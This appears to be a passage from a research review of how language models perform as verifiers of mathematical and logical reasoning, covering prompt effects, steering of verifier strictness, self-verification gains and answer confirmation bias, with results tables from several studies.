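Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, wanted models to learn from their own verdicts, so they tested whether a prompt written for a particular task beats a general one. They compared one task-specific prompt with three generic ones, using two sizes of Google's open Gemma 3 model. The tasks were MATH problems and Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. The table gives the accuracy of single verdicts.

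| Prompt | 4B, MATH | 27B, MATH | 4B, puzzles | 27B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 85.0% | 91.7% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| Generic 1 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 57.8% | 90.0% |
| Generic 2 | 86.7% | 92.2% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Generic 3 | 80.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 72.8% |

The task-specific prompt was never the best. But each column has only 60 questions, so a gap of four or five points is about three questions and could easily be chance. The order of the generic prompts also changed between columns: the third was worst on MATH and best on the puzzles for the small model. Only the 22-point range in the last column is too large to dismiss.

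Qi and colleagues report accuracy and precision but not the two error rates. On the puzzles, the larger model's precision was 84.7% with the task-specific prompt and 90.5% with the first generic one. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply that the model accepted more solutions under the generic prompt and that a larger share of the accepted ones were correct. A prompt that only made the model more lenient would normally increase the number of accepted solutions but lower the share that were correct. The generic prompt therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, although the difference in precision is small for a sample of this size.

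One possible reason is that the task-specific prompt set a different standard. Its instructions were to reject solutions with missed cases or unsupported conclusions, while the generic prompt that the team prints covers only contradictions with the conditions of the problem. A solution can skip a case and still identify every liar. If the labels counted such a solution as correct, a verifier that followed the task-specific instructions would reject it, and the rejection would count as a false alarm.

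A prompt can also help by naming the kind of error to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares three judging prompts on reasoning with planted errors of known types. A generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and another listed the types. With the list, the judge detected 48 percentage points more of the omissions and raised no more false alarms on clean reasoning. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts, which the judge caught more than 75% of the time with all three. The gain on omissions is a real improvement by the test above, but part of it may come from a clearer definition of an error, since a reader could reasonably doubt that a missing step is a "factual or logical error". Listing the types also requires the user to know which errors to expect, and it is most important to catch the unexpected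 ones.

Optimising a prompt only for error detection can make a model flag correct proofs as wrong. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that, with a collection of such prompts, small models could find most errors in proofs but also flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers judged the prompts too strict to use alone and ran a second search for a combination that would also accept correct proofs.

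### Checks that never reach a verdict

All these comparisons assume that the verifier gives a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models used without further training often didn't. The paper tested open models from late 2024 and early 2025 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Some models ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch, so they never gave the requested "yes" or "no". Others gave a decision in the wrong format, repeated themselves, or kept checking until they ran out of tokens.

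In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model had to check a solution that evaluated an infinite continued fraction. It found an error in step 6 and concluded that the solution was flawed from there on. It could have stopped, but it went on to calculate the value itself. It got the correct value, √2 (about 1.414), by algebra, then got 2.414 from a faulty numerical check. It spent the rest of its output trying to reconcile the two.

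Checks with an accurate verdict usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens. Inaccurate checks varied more in length, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, so longer checks from these models were more likely to be wrong.

Changing a few words in the instructions moved the F1 score by up to 3 or 4 points. Changing the form of the verdict moved it more, as these results for the OlympiadBench problems show. Guessing would score 39.1.

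| Model | Requested verdict | F1 | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One yes or no | 50.6 | 7.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | First wrong step, then yes or no | 65.4 | 18.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | A label for every step | 40.1 | 6.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | One yes or no | 72.8 | 13.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | First wrong step, then yes or no | 77.7 | 17.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | A label for every step | 73.3 | 14.6% |

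For both models, the prompt with the best score also produced the most unusable output. How much this matters depends on how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict. Treating missing verdicts as rejections makes the system stricter, and treating them as acceptances makes it more lenient, even though the model's judgement is the same. The F1 score doesn't separate these effects from real changes in how well the model distinguishes correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning.

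Khalifa and colleagues removed most of the problem by training the models on just 1,000 example checks that had the right format, a moderate length and correct verdicts on every step. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 72.8 to 87.3, and its share of unusable outputs fell from 13.3% to 2.3%. The models must already have had much of the ability to verify, since so few examples were enough. The team still noticed that after a verifier labelled one step incorrect, it became more likely to label later steps incorrect.

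### An earlier audit and repair in the context

A verifier's previous work can also affect its verdict on a different problem. In many automated systems, one model audits a solution, repairs it and moves on to the next in the same conversation. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether this history changes the next audit by keeping the current task byte-for-byte identical and varying only what came before it.

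One study took 929 correct and 929 wrong traces from ProcessBench, matched by problem source, and had three open models judge each trace eight times. It repeated everything with five wordings of the request, such as "Audit the solution now" and "Give your audit". In the main condition, the conversation already contained an exchange about another problem, in which the same model had audited a solution and then answered the request "Now produce the corrected solution." The conditions with an earlier exchange used 465 of the correct traces. The models' extended reasoning was turned off so that every audit had the same output budget.

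Any earlier exchange makes the context longer, so the main comparison was with a filler exchange of matching length. In the filler, the model restated a problem in its own words, and the text contained no mention of errors or corrections. Compared with this filler, an earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording.

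Other controls tested parts of the exchange separately. In one, the model audited the other solution but then restated its conclusion without repairing anything. In another, the earlier solution contained a real error for the model to find and correct. The table gives the results for the main wording, with every row after the first in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

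| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate with no earlier exchange | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Audit and repair, compared with filler | −4.0 | −3.6 | −8.8 |
| Audit and restatement, compared with filler | −3.0 | −0.9* | −3.0* |
| Repair, compared with restatement | −1.3 | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| Real error repaired, compared with ordinary exchange | −0.5* | −3.8 | −5.6 |

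The filler made almost no difference to two of the models and raised the third's false-alarm rate by 1.6 points, so context length doesn't explain the effect. Across all five wordings, the audit with a restatement had a reliable effect in 12 of 15 combinations and the repair in 10. The results for the main wording alone wrongly suggest that the repair matters more than the audit.

The last row tests a rival explanation. Earlier research by Sid-Ali Temkit found that a model's judgements drift toward the tone of the preceding conversation, especially a negative one. If that explained the results, a model that has just reported an error should flag more. Ministral flagged less, by 4.1 to 5.9 points across the five wordings. Only Ministral's results are a proper test, because the larger Qwen model showed a reliable effect with only one wording, and 37 of the smaller one's 50 supposed repairs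 still ended by calling the solution correct.

With an earlier audit and repair, the models became more lenient, but their ability to distinguish wrong traces from correct ones did not change reliably. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6%, and the share of wrong traces it flagged also fell, from 96.9% to 95.7%. By the formulas in the first section, its d′ rose only slightly, from about 1.37 to 1.40, while c moved toward leniency, from about −1.18 to −1.02. Across all 15 combinations, c moved toward leniency, and the change was statistically reliable in 13, while the change in d′ was reliable in none. However, the test for d′ was only half as sensitive, and 13 of the 15 estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so a small improvement in discrimination remains possible.

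The shift was still useful, because the models had been too strict. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, reliably in six. The researchers read 50 false alarms that Ministral had raised with no earlier exchange. Forty-one were wrong, eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one pointed to a probable mistake in the benchmark's labels. In one case the model wrote that 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 "is correct" but still flagged the step for its treatment of units. None of the 21 arithmetic and algebra flags in the sample was defensible, and these two types made up 97% of the reduction. Only one person read the sample, which covered one model and one wording.

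This gain in balanced accuracy disappeared when the two Qwen models could reason at length. Without an earlier exchange, their false-alarm rates were only about 6%, and an earlier audit and repair lowered them by a little over one percentage point. The proportional drop was about as large as before and again reflected a change in threshold, but with so few false alarms to begin with, greater leniency could do little to improve balanced accuracy.

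The researchers chose the three models because instructions changed how strict they were. They told each model that solutions of this kind rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers are criticized more for false alarms than for missed errors. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by 13.9 points, but the larger Qwen model's fell by only 1.8, which could be chance. An instruction to be strict raised the larger Qwen model's rate by 12.3 points, and even a plain restatement of the task raised it by 6.8. Two Gemma models hardly responded to any of these instructions, and the researchers excluded both from the main analysis. In one of them, an earlier audit and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points, so the leniency effect does not occur in every model. Nobody has yet tested it on closed frontier models.

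In some conditions, the prompt announced that the model, or another model, would have to correct the solution after the audit. Wherever this announcement had a reliable effect on the Qwen models' discrimination (d′), discrimination got worse.

### Changing strictness from inside the model

Instructions and context affect a verifier's strictness indirectly. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed strictness directly by editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. The team is largely the same one that wrote *Variation in Verification*.

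The team began by reading failed checks from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and found that many were superficial. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier repeated the step without recalculating and accepted it. In other cases, it treated a minor wording issue as an error. These checks seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. The team hypothesized that the model leans toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph checking that step, and that this leaning is present in the activations at the preceding paragraph break.

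To test this, they had the model check each of 500 wrong solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They recorded the activations just before the paragraph about the wrong step and calculated a steering vector:

d = (average activation before a correct rejection) − (average activation before a false acceptance)

Because both averages come from the same solutions, the difference should mostly reflect the verdict and not the subject matter. During a new check, the team adds the vector at every paragraph break and rescales the result to the original length:

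h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A second vector, built from correct solutions in the same way, makes the verifier more lenient. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict vector removed up to 33.3% of the cases where the verifier accepted a solution containing an error, and the lenient vector removed up to 56.5% of false alarms. The effect was concentrated around layer 22 of 36.

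With the strict vector, the model also wrote different checks. In the example above, it recalculated the expression, got x + 59 and rejected the step. This supports the claim that something important happens before the paragraph begins, but the model need not have reached a verdict by then. The vector could equally represent a tendency to recalculate, which would lead to more rejections wherever a step is wrong.

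Applying one vector everywhere led to the familiar trade-off, in which the strict vector caught more errors but rejected more correct solutions, and the lenient vector did the reverse. To improve on this, the team trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations for the problem and solution to estimate whether the solution is correct. The system steers toward strictness if the probe rates the solution as probably wrong, and toward leniency if it rates it as probably right. It doesn't steer at paragraph breaks where the activations already point in the intended direction. The team trained the probe on thousands of labelled solutions, so the system can draw on evidence about correctness that the prompted verifier wasn't using.

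The team compared this selective steering with better prompting. Their "critical" prompt is the standard ProcessBench prompt with added instructions to recalculate and to be "as critical as possible". They applied selective steering on top of this prompt. The table shows averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Model | Method | Correct traces accepted | First errors located | Benchmark score | Plain average |
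|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard prompt | 85.5% | 12.0% | 20.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt | 60.5% | 16.0% | 25.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt and steering | 68.8% | 19.1% | 29.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard prompt | 82.2% | 55.2% | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt | 83.2% | 60.6% | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt and steering | 83.7% | 63.7% | 72.3 | 73.7 |

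The critical prompt made the larger model a better verifier, since it located more errors and accepted slightly more correct traces. In the smaller model, the same prompt raised the share of errors located by four points, but it also raised the share of correct traces rejected by 25 points. The smaller model's benchmark score still rose, because the score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracy rates and depends mostly on the lower one. Steering then improved both rates in both models, although the smaller model's plain average of the two rates stayed below what it had been with the standard prompt. This average is slightly stricter than balanced accuracy, since the verifier must also identify the right step.

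The critical prompt also failed to carry over to Hard2Verify, a set of solutions to recent competition problems, where it didn't help Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The team used a different prompt there that described the model as a "strict, reliable math grader".

| Method on Hard2Verify | Correct traces accepted | First errors located | Benchmark score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
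| Standard prompt | 94.0% | 12.8% | 22.4 | 53.4 |
| Strict-grader prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% | 29.1 | 48.3 |
| Strict-grader prompt, majority of eight checks | 92.1% | 18.8% | 31.2 | 55.5 |
| Strict-grader prompt and steering | 76.2% | 21.5% | 33.4 | 48.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that steering beats a majority vote over eight checks with a seventh of the compute. That holds for the benchmark score, but steering loses by more than six points on the plain average because the majority vote accepted many more correct traces. Steering improved FARE-20B, a model trained as a verifier, by either measure, raising the share of errors it located from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of correct traces it accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%.

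When one rate rises and the other falls, as with the strict-grader prompt, researchers can compare prompts fairly only if the prompts are equally strict. To make them so, they can run each prompt many times on the same traces, as Zhao and colleagues did, and adjust the number of objections needed to reject a trace until every prompt has the same false-alarm rate. The better prompt is then the one that catches more of the wrong traces.

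## Measurements across many models and problems

The experiments in the previous section kept the traces fixed and changed the prompt. Large surveys mostly keep the prompt fixed and vary the generator, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. They show how widespread an error is, but they are weaker evidence about its causes, because strong models also differ from weak ones in age, size and training.

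### Harder problems and stronger generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge solutions written by all 15 models. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and a trace counted as correct if its final answer was right. The team measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of attempts that succeeded. In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags then match. Only 7.5% of attempts reached the correct answer, 1/3.

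The verifiers accepted a larger share of correct traces on easier problems, but the share of wrong traces they flagged showed no clear trend with difficulty. The team suggests that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is probably wrong, so it rejects correct traces that reach a different answer. Its answer will usually differ from those in wrong traces too, so it still flags them.

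This would also explain why balanced accuracy fell below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three answer options. With three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong one would reject every correct trace. It would reject only about half of the wrong traces, because each of them chose one of the same two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy would be the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. With ten options it would be 44%, and with open-ended answers close to 50%. The survey found no such dip in mathematics or in the ten-option knowledge questions.

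The generator's strength, by contrast, mainly affected how many errors the verifiers caught. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The team used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong and took one wrong solution per problem from each, so the gap can't be due to the strong generator's errors coming from harder problems. In the solutions the team read, weak generators tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones tended to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

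Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, showed the same two patterns. Unlike the other models, they also flagged more of the wrong traces on easier problems.

The verifier's own problem-solving ability mattered too, but its effect depended on the difficulty of the problem. The table gives the mathematics results.

| Attempts that succeed, across all models | Verifier's balanced accuracy as its own success rate rises |
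|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Rises a little, then levels off near 65% once the verifier solves 10–20% of problems |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rises steadily, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rises steadily, then steeply once the verifier solves about 90% |

On hard knowledge and reasoning questions, better solvers were not better verifiers. "Hard" here means hard for 15 models from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show that every verifier fails on hard problems. The data don't cover current models that solve most of these problems.

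### Benchmarks with labelled steps

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify have human labels for individual steps, so a trace can be marked as faulty even if its final answer is right. The table shows results that Zhou and colleagues collected for their 2026 experiments on steering verifiers, with the four parts of ProcessBench ordered from easiest to hardest. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct traces the verifier accepted, and the second is the share of first errors it located.

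| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% / 69% | 94% / 46% | 93% / 33% | 88% / 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96% / 62% | 91% / 46% | 88% / 36% | 83% / 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% / 55% | 83% / 58% | 76% / 54% | 73% / 54% |

On harder problems, Qwen3-8B accepted fewer correct traces but located about as many errors, which fits the pattern in *Variation in Verification*. The two larger, older models don't fit it, because they still accepted most correct traces but the share of errors they located fell by a third or more. ProcessBench requires the verifier to locate the error, which is harder than noticing that the answer is wrong, so this result doesn't strictly conflict with the paper's. But the claim that difficulty affects only whether verifiers accept correct traces is too general.

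ProcessBench is now too easy to distinguish the best verifiers from one another. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. By their strict standard, a step is wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake or uses a result without justifying it, and 42% of the steps failed.

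The paper's main results are the mean (m) and the harmonic mean (h) of two rates, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps flagged. These are enough to recover both rates:

rates = m ± √(m × (m − h))

| Verifier on Hard2Verify | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
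| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

The weakest verifiers marked nearly every step correct. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5 out of 100 at locating the first error, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench.

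Newer models haven't clearly improved on GPT-5's result. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, ran GPT-5.4 with the benchmark's original prompt and got a harmonic mean of 85.3, against 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 69.4. Opus 4.6 flagged 62.5% of the wrong steps, and its harmonic mean implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones. Part of its leniency may come from the prompt's instruction to discard any objection that isn't specific enough. Scores were lower on DeltaBench, a set of long traces that also covers science and code, where GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 and Opus 4.6 58.4.

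Verifiers can catch many errors on one attempt that they miss on another. Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times on each trace and had the three runs debate their findings. The best single run scored about 69 and the debate scored 82.3, mainly because it caught more errors. Pooling everything the runs flagged gave most of the benefit in their experiments. Majority voting did badly because the runs seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than one check. Longer reasoning helped much more, raising gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6.

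### Judging one's own or a relative's work

In many systems the same model writes the trace and checks it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this arrangement against others with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a verifier adds by its "verifier gain":

gain = precision − generator's accuracy

In the first section's example of 1,000 traces, the generator was right 70% of the time and 84.7% of the accepted traces were correct, so the gain is 14.7 percentage points. This is the expected improvement if the generator keeps producing traces until the verifier accepts one.

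On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or other models in its family, and the less often, by a slight margin, it accepted wrong answers from other families.

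Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward familiar reasoning. They measured how similar two models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of the text. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the two models belonged to different families. False acceptances also rose with a second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. Under this measure, the gain fell as similarity rose for models from different families, but not for models from the same family.

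A bias toward familiar reasoning is plausible, but the gain also depends on how good the generator is. If a is the generator's accuracy, T the share of correct traces the verifier accepts and F the share of wrong ones it accepts, then

gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / [aT + (1 − a)F]

Paired with a generator that is right 95% of the time, the example verifier (T = 95%, F = 40%) would have a gain of only 2.8 points, although its T and F are the same. When a strong model checks its own answers, the generator is also strong, so the gain shrinks even without any bias.

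The results in *Variation in Verification* might explain the rise in false acceptances, which this arithmetic doesn't. Stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, whichever model is the verifier. A strong model gets those errors when it checks its own work, while the traces it gets from other families include many by weaker models. Strong models may also resemble each other, in which case similarity and generator strength would rise together. The families also overlap somewhat, since the "DeepSeek" models in this survey are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, but the survey counts them as unrelated to Qwen2.5.

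Hard2Verify offers a small test of self-preference in stronger models, because the three models that generated its solutions also judged their own and one another's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, probably because those errors were hard to find and not because of favouritism. Gemini's judgements of correct steps are clearer evidence of a preference, since it accepted 92.9% of its own and only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

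Lu and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that reasoning models may already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected every error it can recognise, the remaining errors are the ones its checks miss, and a second check by the same model will probably miss them too. The model would then accept more of its own wrong answers without favouring them. The keyword count is only indirect evidence, since "wait" may be a habit of style and the count doesn't show whether a check corrected anything.

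The effect of further training also fits both explanations. Training that improved problem-solving in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking, but raised the gain from checking other families. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to match errors by difficulty, which neither survey did. They could choose wrong traces that several unrelated verifiers miss equally often, for example, and then compare how often the generator itself accepts them.

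### Whether leniency is universal

Most of the results so far show verifiers accepting too many wrong solutions. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports the same tendency for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed a small error in an otherwise correct solution. Rubrics with explicit criteria made their verdicts more accurate.

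Frontier models vary a great deal in this respect. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems and tested 11 verifiers on them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates using the first section's formulas. A positive c means the verifier is lenient.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | d′ | c |
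|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 1.4 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.5 | +1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 1.4 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 scores 76.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4 on the benchmark's own measure, the harmonic mean. Their d′ values are almost the same, so most of that gap seems to come from a difference in strictness, though d′ should be compared cautiously between strict and lenient verifiers. The proofs are also an unusual sample, because the team kept those on which repeated checks by one open model disagreed.

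When Kong and colleagues also required the verifier to give the right reason, GPT-5.5's share of invalid proofs rejected fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 37.9% to 35.0%. GPT-5.5, the stricter verifier, caught more invalid proofs, but about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation, compared with about 8% for Opus 4.8.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, and the researchers attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation. Its two error rates are still nearly equal on the full set, but it was plainly too strict on a subset of doctoral-level problems, where it accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs. The experts for AdvancedMathBench distinguished errors that invalidate a proof from slips that are easy to repair, whereas Hard2Verify counts an unjustified step as wrong.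 A verifier that objects to every gap would therefore do better on Hard2Verify.

Changing the prompt can turn a lenient verifier into a strict one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on human-graded olympiad proofs. With a prompt enforcing strict step-by-step grading, most of the models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3 points. Averaged over three prompts, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. In some of these false acceptances, the small model repeated the flawed argument as if it were sound, while in others it supplied the missing justification itself and gave the proof credit for it.

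Other verifiers flag too much, as Ministral-3-14B and most of the models tested on financial statements did in the earlier sections. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 recent models on a related task, writing programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted 79.2% of correct work on tasks about tool calls but only 27.7% on tasks about an agent's effect on the state of its environment. A program can reject correct work because of a rigid condition or a bug, so these results aren't evidence about how a model reads a trace.

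Verifiers are therefore often lenient, especially when a weak verifier judges a strong generator. But on the same task and traces, verifiers range from roughly neutral to very lenient, and some prompts make them too strict. The surveys also don't show how much answer confirmation bias contributes to this leniency, because their traces differ in both reasoning and answers.

### Whether verifying is easier than solving

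Some problems, such as Sudoku, are inherently much easier to check than to solve, but checking the product of two 4 × 4 matrices takes almost as much work as calculating it. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics than on factual and scientific questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the generator.

Studies that directly compare how accurately models solve and verify problems have reached conflicting results. Pandit and colleagues found that the share of its own steps that a model judged accurately was nearly always higher than the share it got right. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks.

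The first comparison favours verification. Suppose a model writes ten steps, six of them correct, and then accepts all ten. It has solved 60% of the steps and judged 60% correctly without checking anything. Even a slight ability to spot errors would raise its judging accuracy above 60%. A model can therefore score higher at verifying than at solving and still verify quite poorly.

The opposite finding, that a model verifies less accurately than it solves, is more informative, at least for questions with one right answer. A model could verify by ignoring the trace, solving the problem itself, and accepting the given answer only if it matches its own. Its verdict would be right whenever its own answer was, so it would verify at least as accurately as it solves. A model that does worse must be verifying some other way, and the obvious possibility is that reading the trace makes a wrong answer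 more convincing.

Verifiers can't use this shortcut on proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Kong and colleagues compared proving and verifying on 31 doctoral-level problems, using 91 proofs. Across the 11 models, proving ability had a rank correlation of 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Better provers were generally stricter, and proving ability had a correlation of only 0.21 with the overall verification score. GPT-5.5 proved 62% of the theorems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, but their verification scores were almost equal, at 58.0 and 58.5.

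## Experiments that keep the reasoning and change the answer

Answer confirmation bias is a verifier's tendency to accept flawed reasoning because its final answer is right or matches an answer supplied to the verifier. The surveys couldn't isolate this bias, but researchers can do so by attaching flawed reasoning to a right answer, or by keeping a trace the same and changing the supplied answer.

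### Bad reasoning for a right answer

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) started with problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, along with their correct solutions. They damaged either the problem or the solution in one of four ways and always kept the original final answer.

| Flaw | What the team did | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the problem that the solution still uses | 258 |
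| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer in academic language | 256 |

A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers would accept the shuffled, incomplete and circular solutions. Nine reasoning models graded all 1,001 solutions from 0 to 3 (flawless), with a prompt to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning. Any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

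| Model | Flawed solutions detected |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The other four models, including GPT 6 Astra, scored between DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the original solutions, and detected at least 97.4% of solutions with wrong answers.

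These figures alone don't prove that the right answer caused the failures, because the solutions also differ in their flaws. Those with wrong answers contain mistakes such as bad arithmetic or a misread problem, while those with right answers contain gaps and disorder. The kind of flaw matters, since the models caught most of the circular solutions, many struggled with shuffled ones, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Sun and colleagues did rule out writing style as the explanation. They had Gemini write 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the originals, and five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them.

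Trained step scorers failed in a similar way. One with 7 billion parameters caught 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. It caught just 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is the automatic training labels described in the first section, which treat a gap as harmless because a strong model can fill it and still reach the right answer.

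The team also tested 195 people in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. Participants solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. This gap was about six points, compared with up to 73 points for the models, and Sun and colleagues conclude that people evaluate reasoning more robustly than the models do.

People's higher detection rate partly reflects greater strictness, since they also marked down 16.9% of the valid solutions, against 3.4% to 9.5% for the models. On solutions with right answers, people's balanced accuracy was 78.8%, compared with between 71% and 74% for GPT 5 and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5. The comparison also favours people because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models' averages include harder MATH problems, on which the models did worse. People were close to chance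 on missing steps, the flaw on which the models also did worst.

### Written checks, probes and patched answers

Sun and colleagues then looked for the cause in the verifiers' written checks. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified whether each verifier solved the problem independently or followed the solution step by step. It also recorded whether the verifier missed the flaw, explained it away or rejected the solution. Verifiers often solved the problem first, confirmed the answer, and then missed the flaw or explained it away. When the answer was wrong, they rarely explained anything away.

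In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives 25 miles as the answer. DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but concluded that the student had used the number "internally" and gave full marks.

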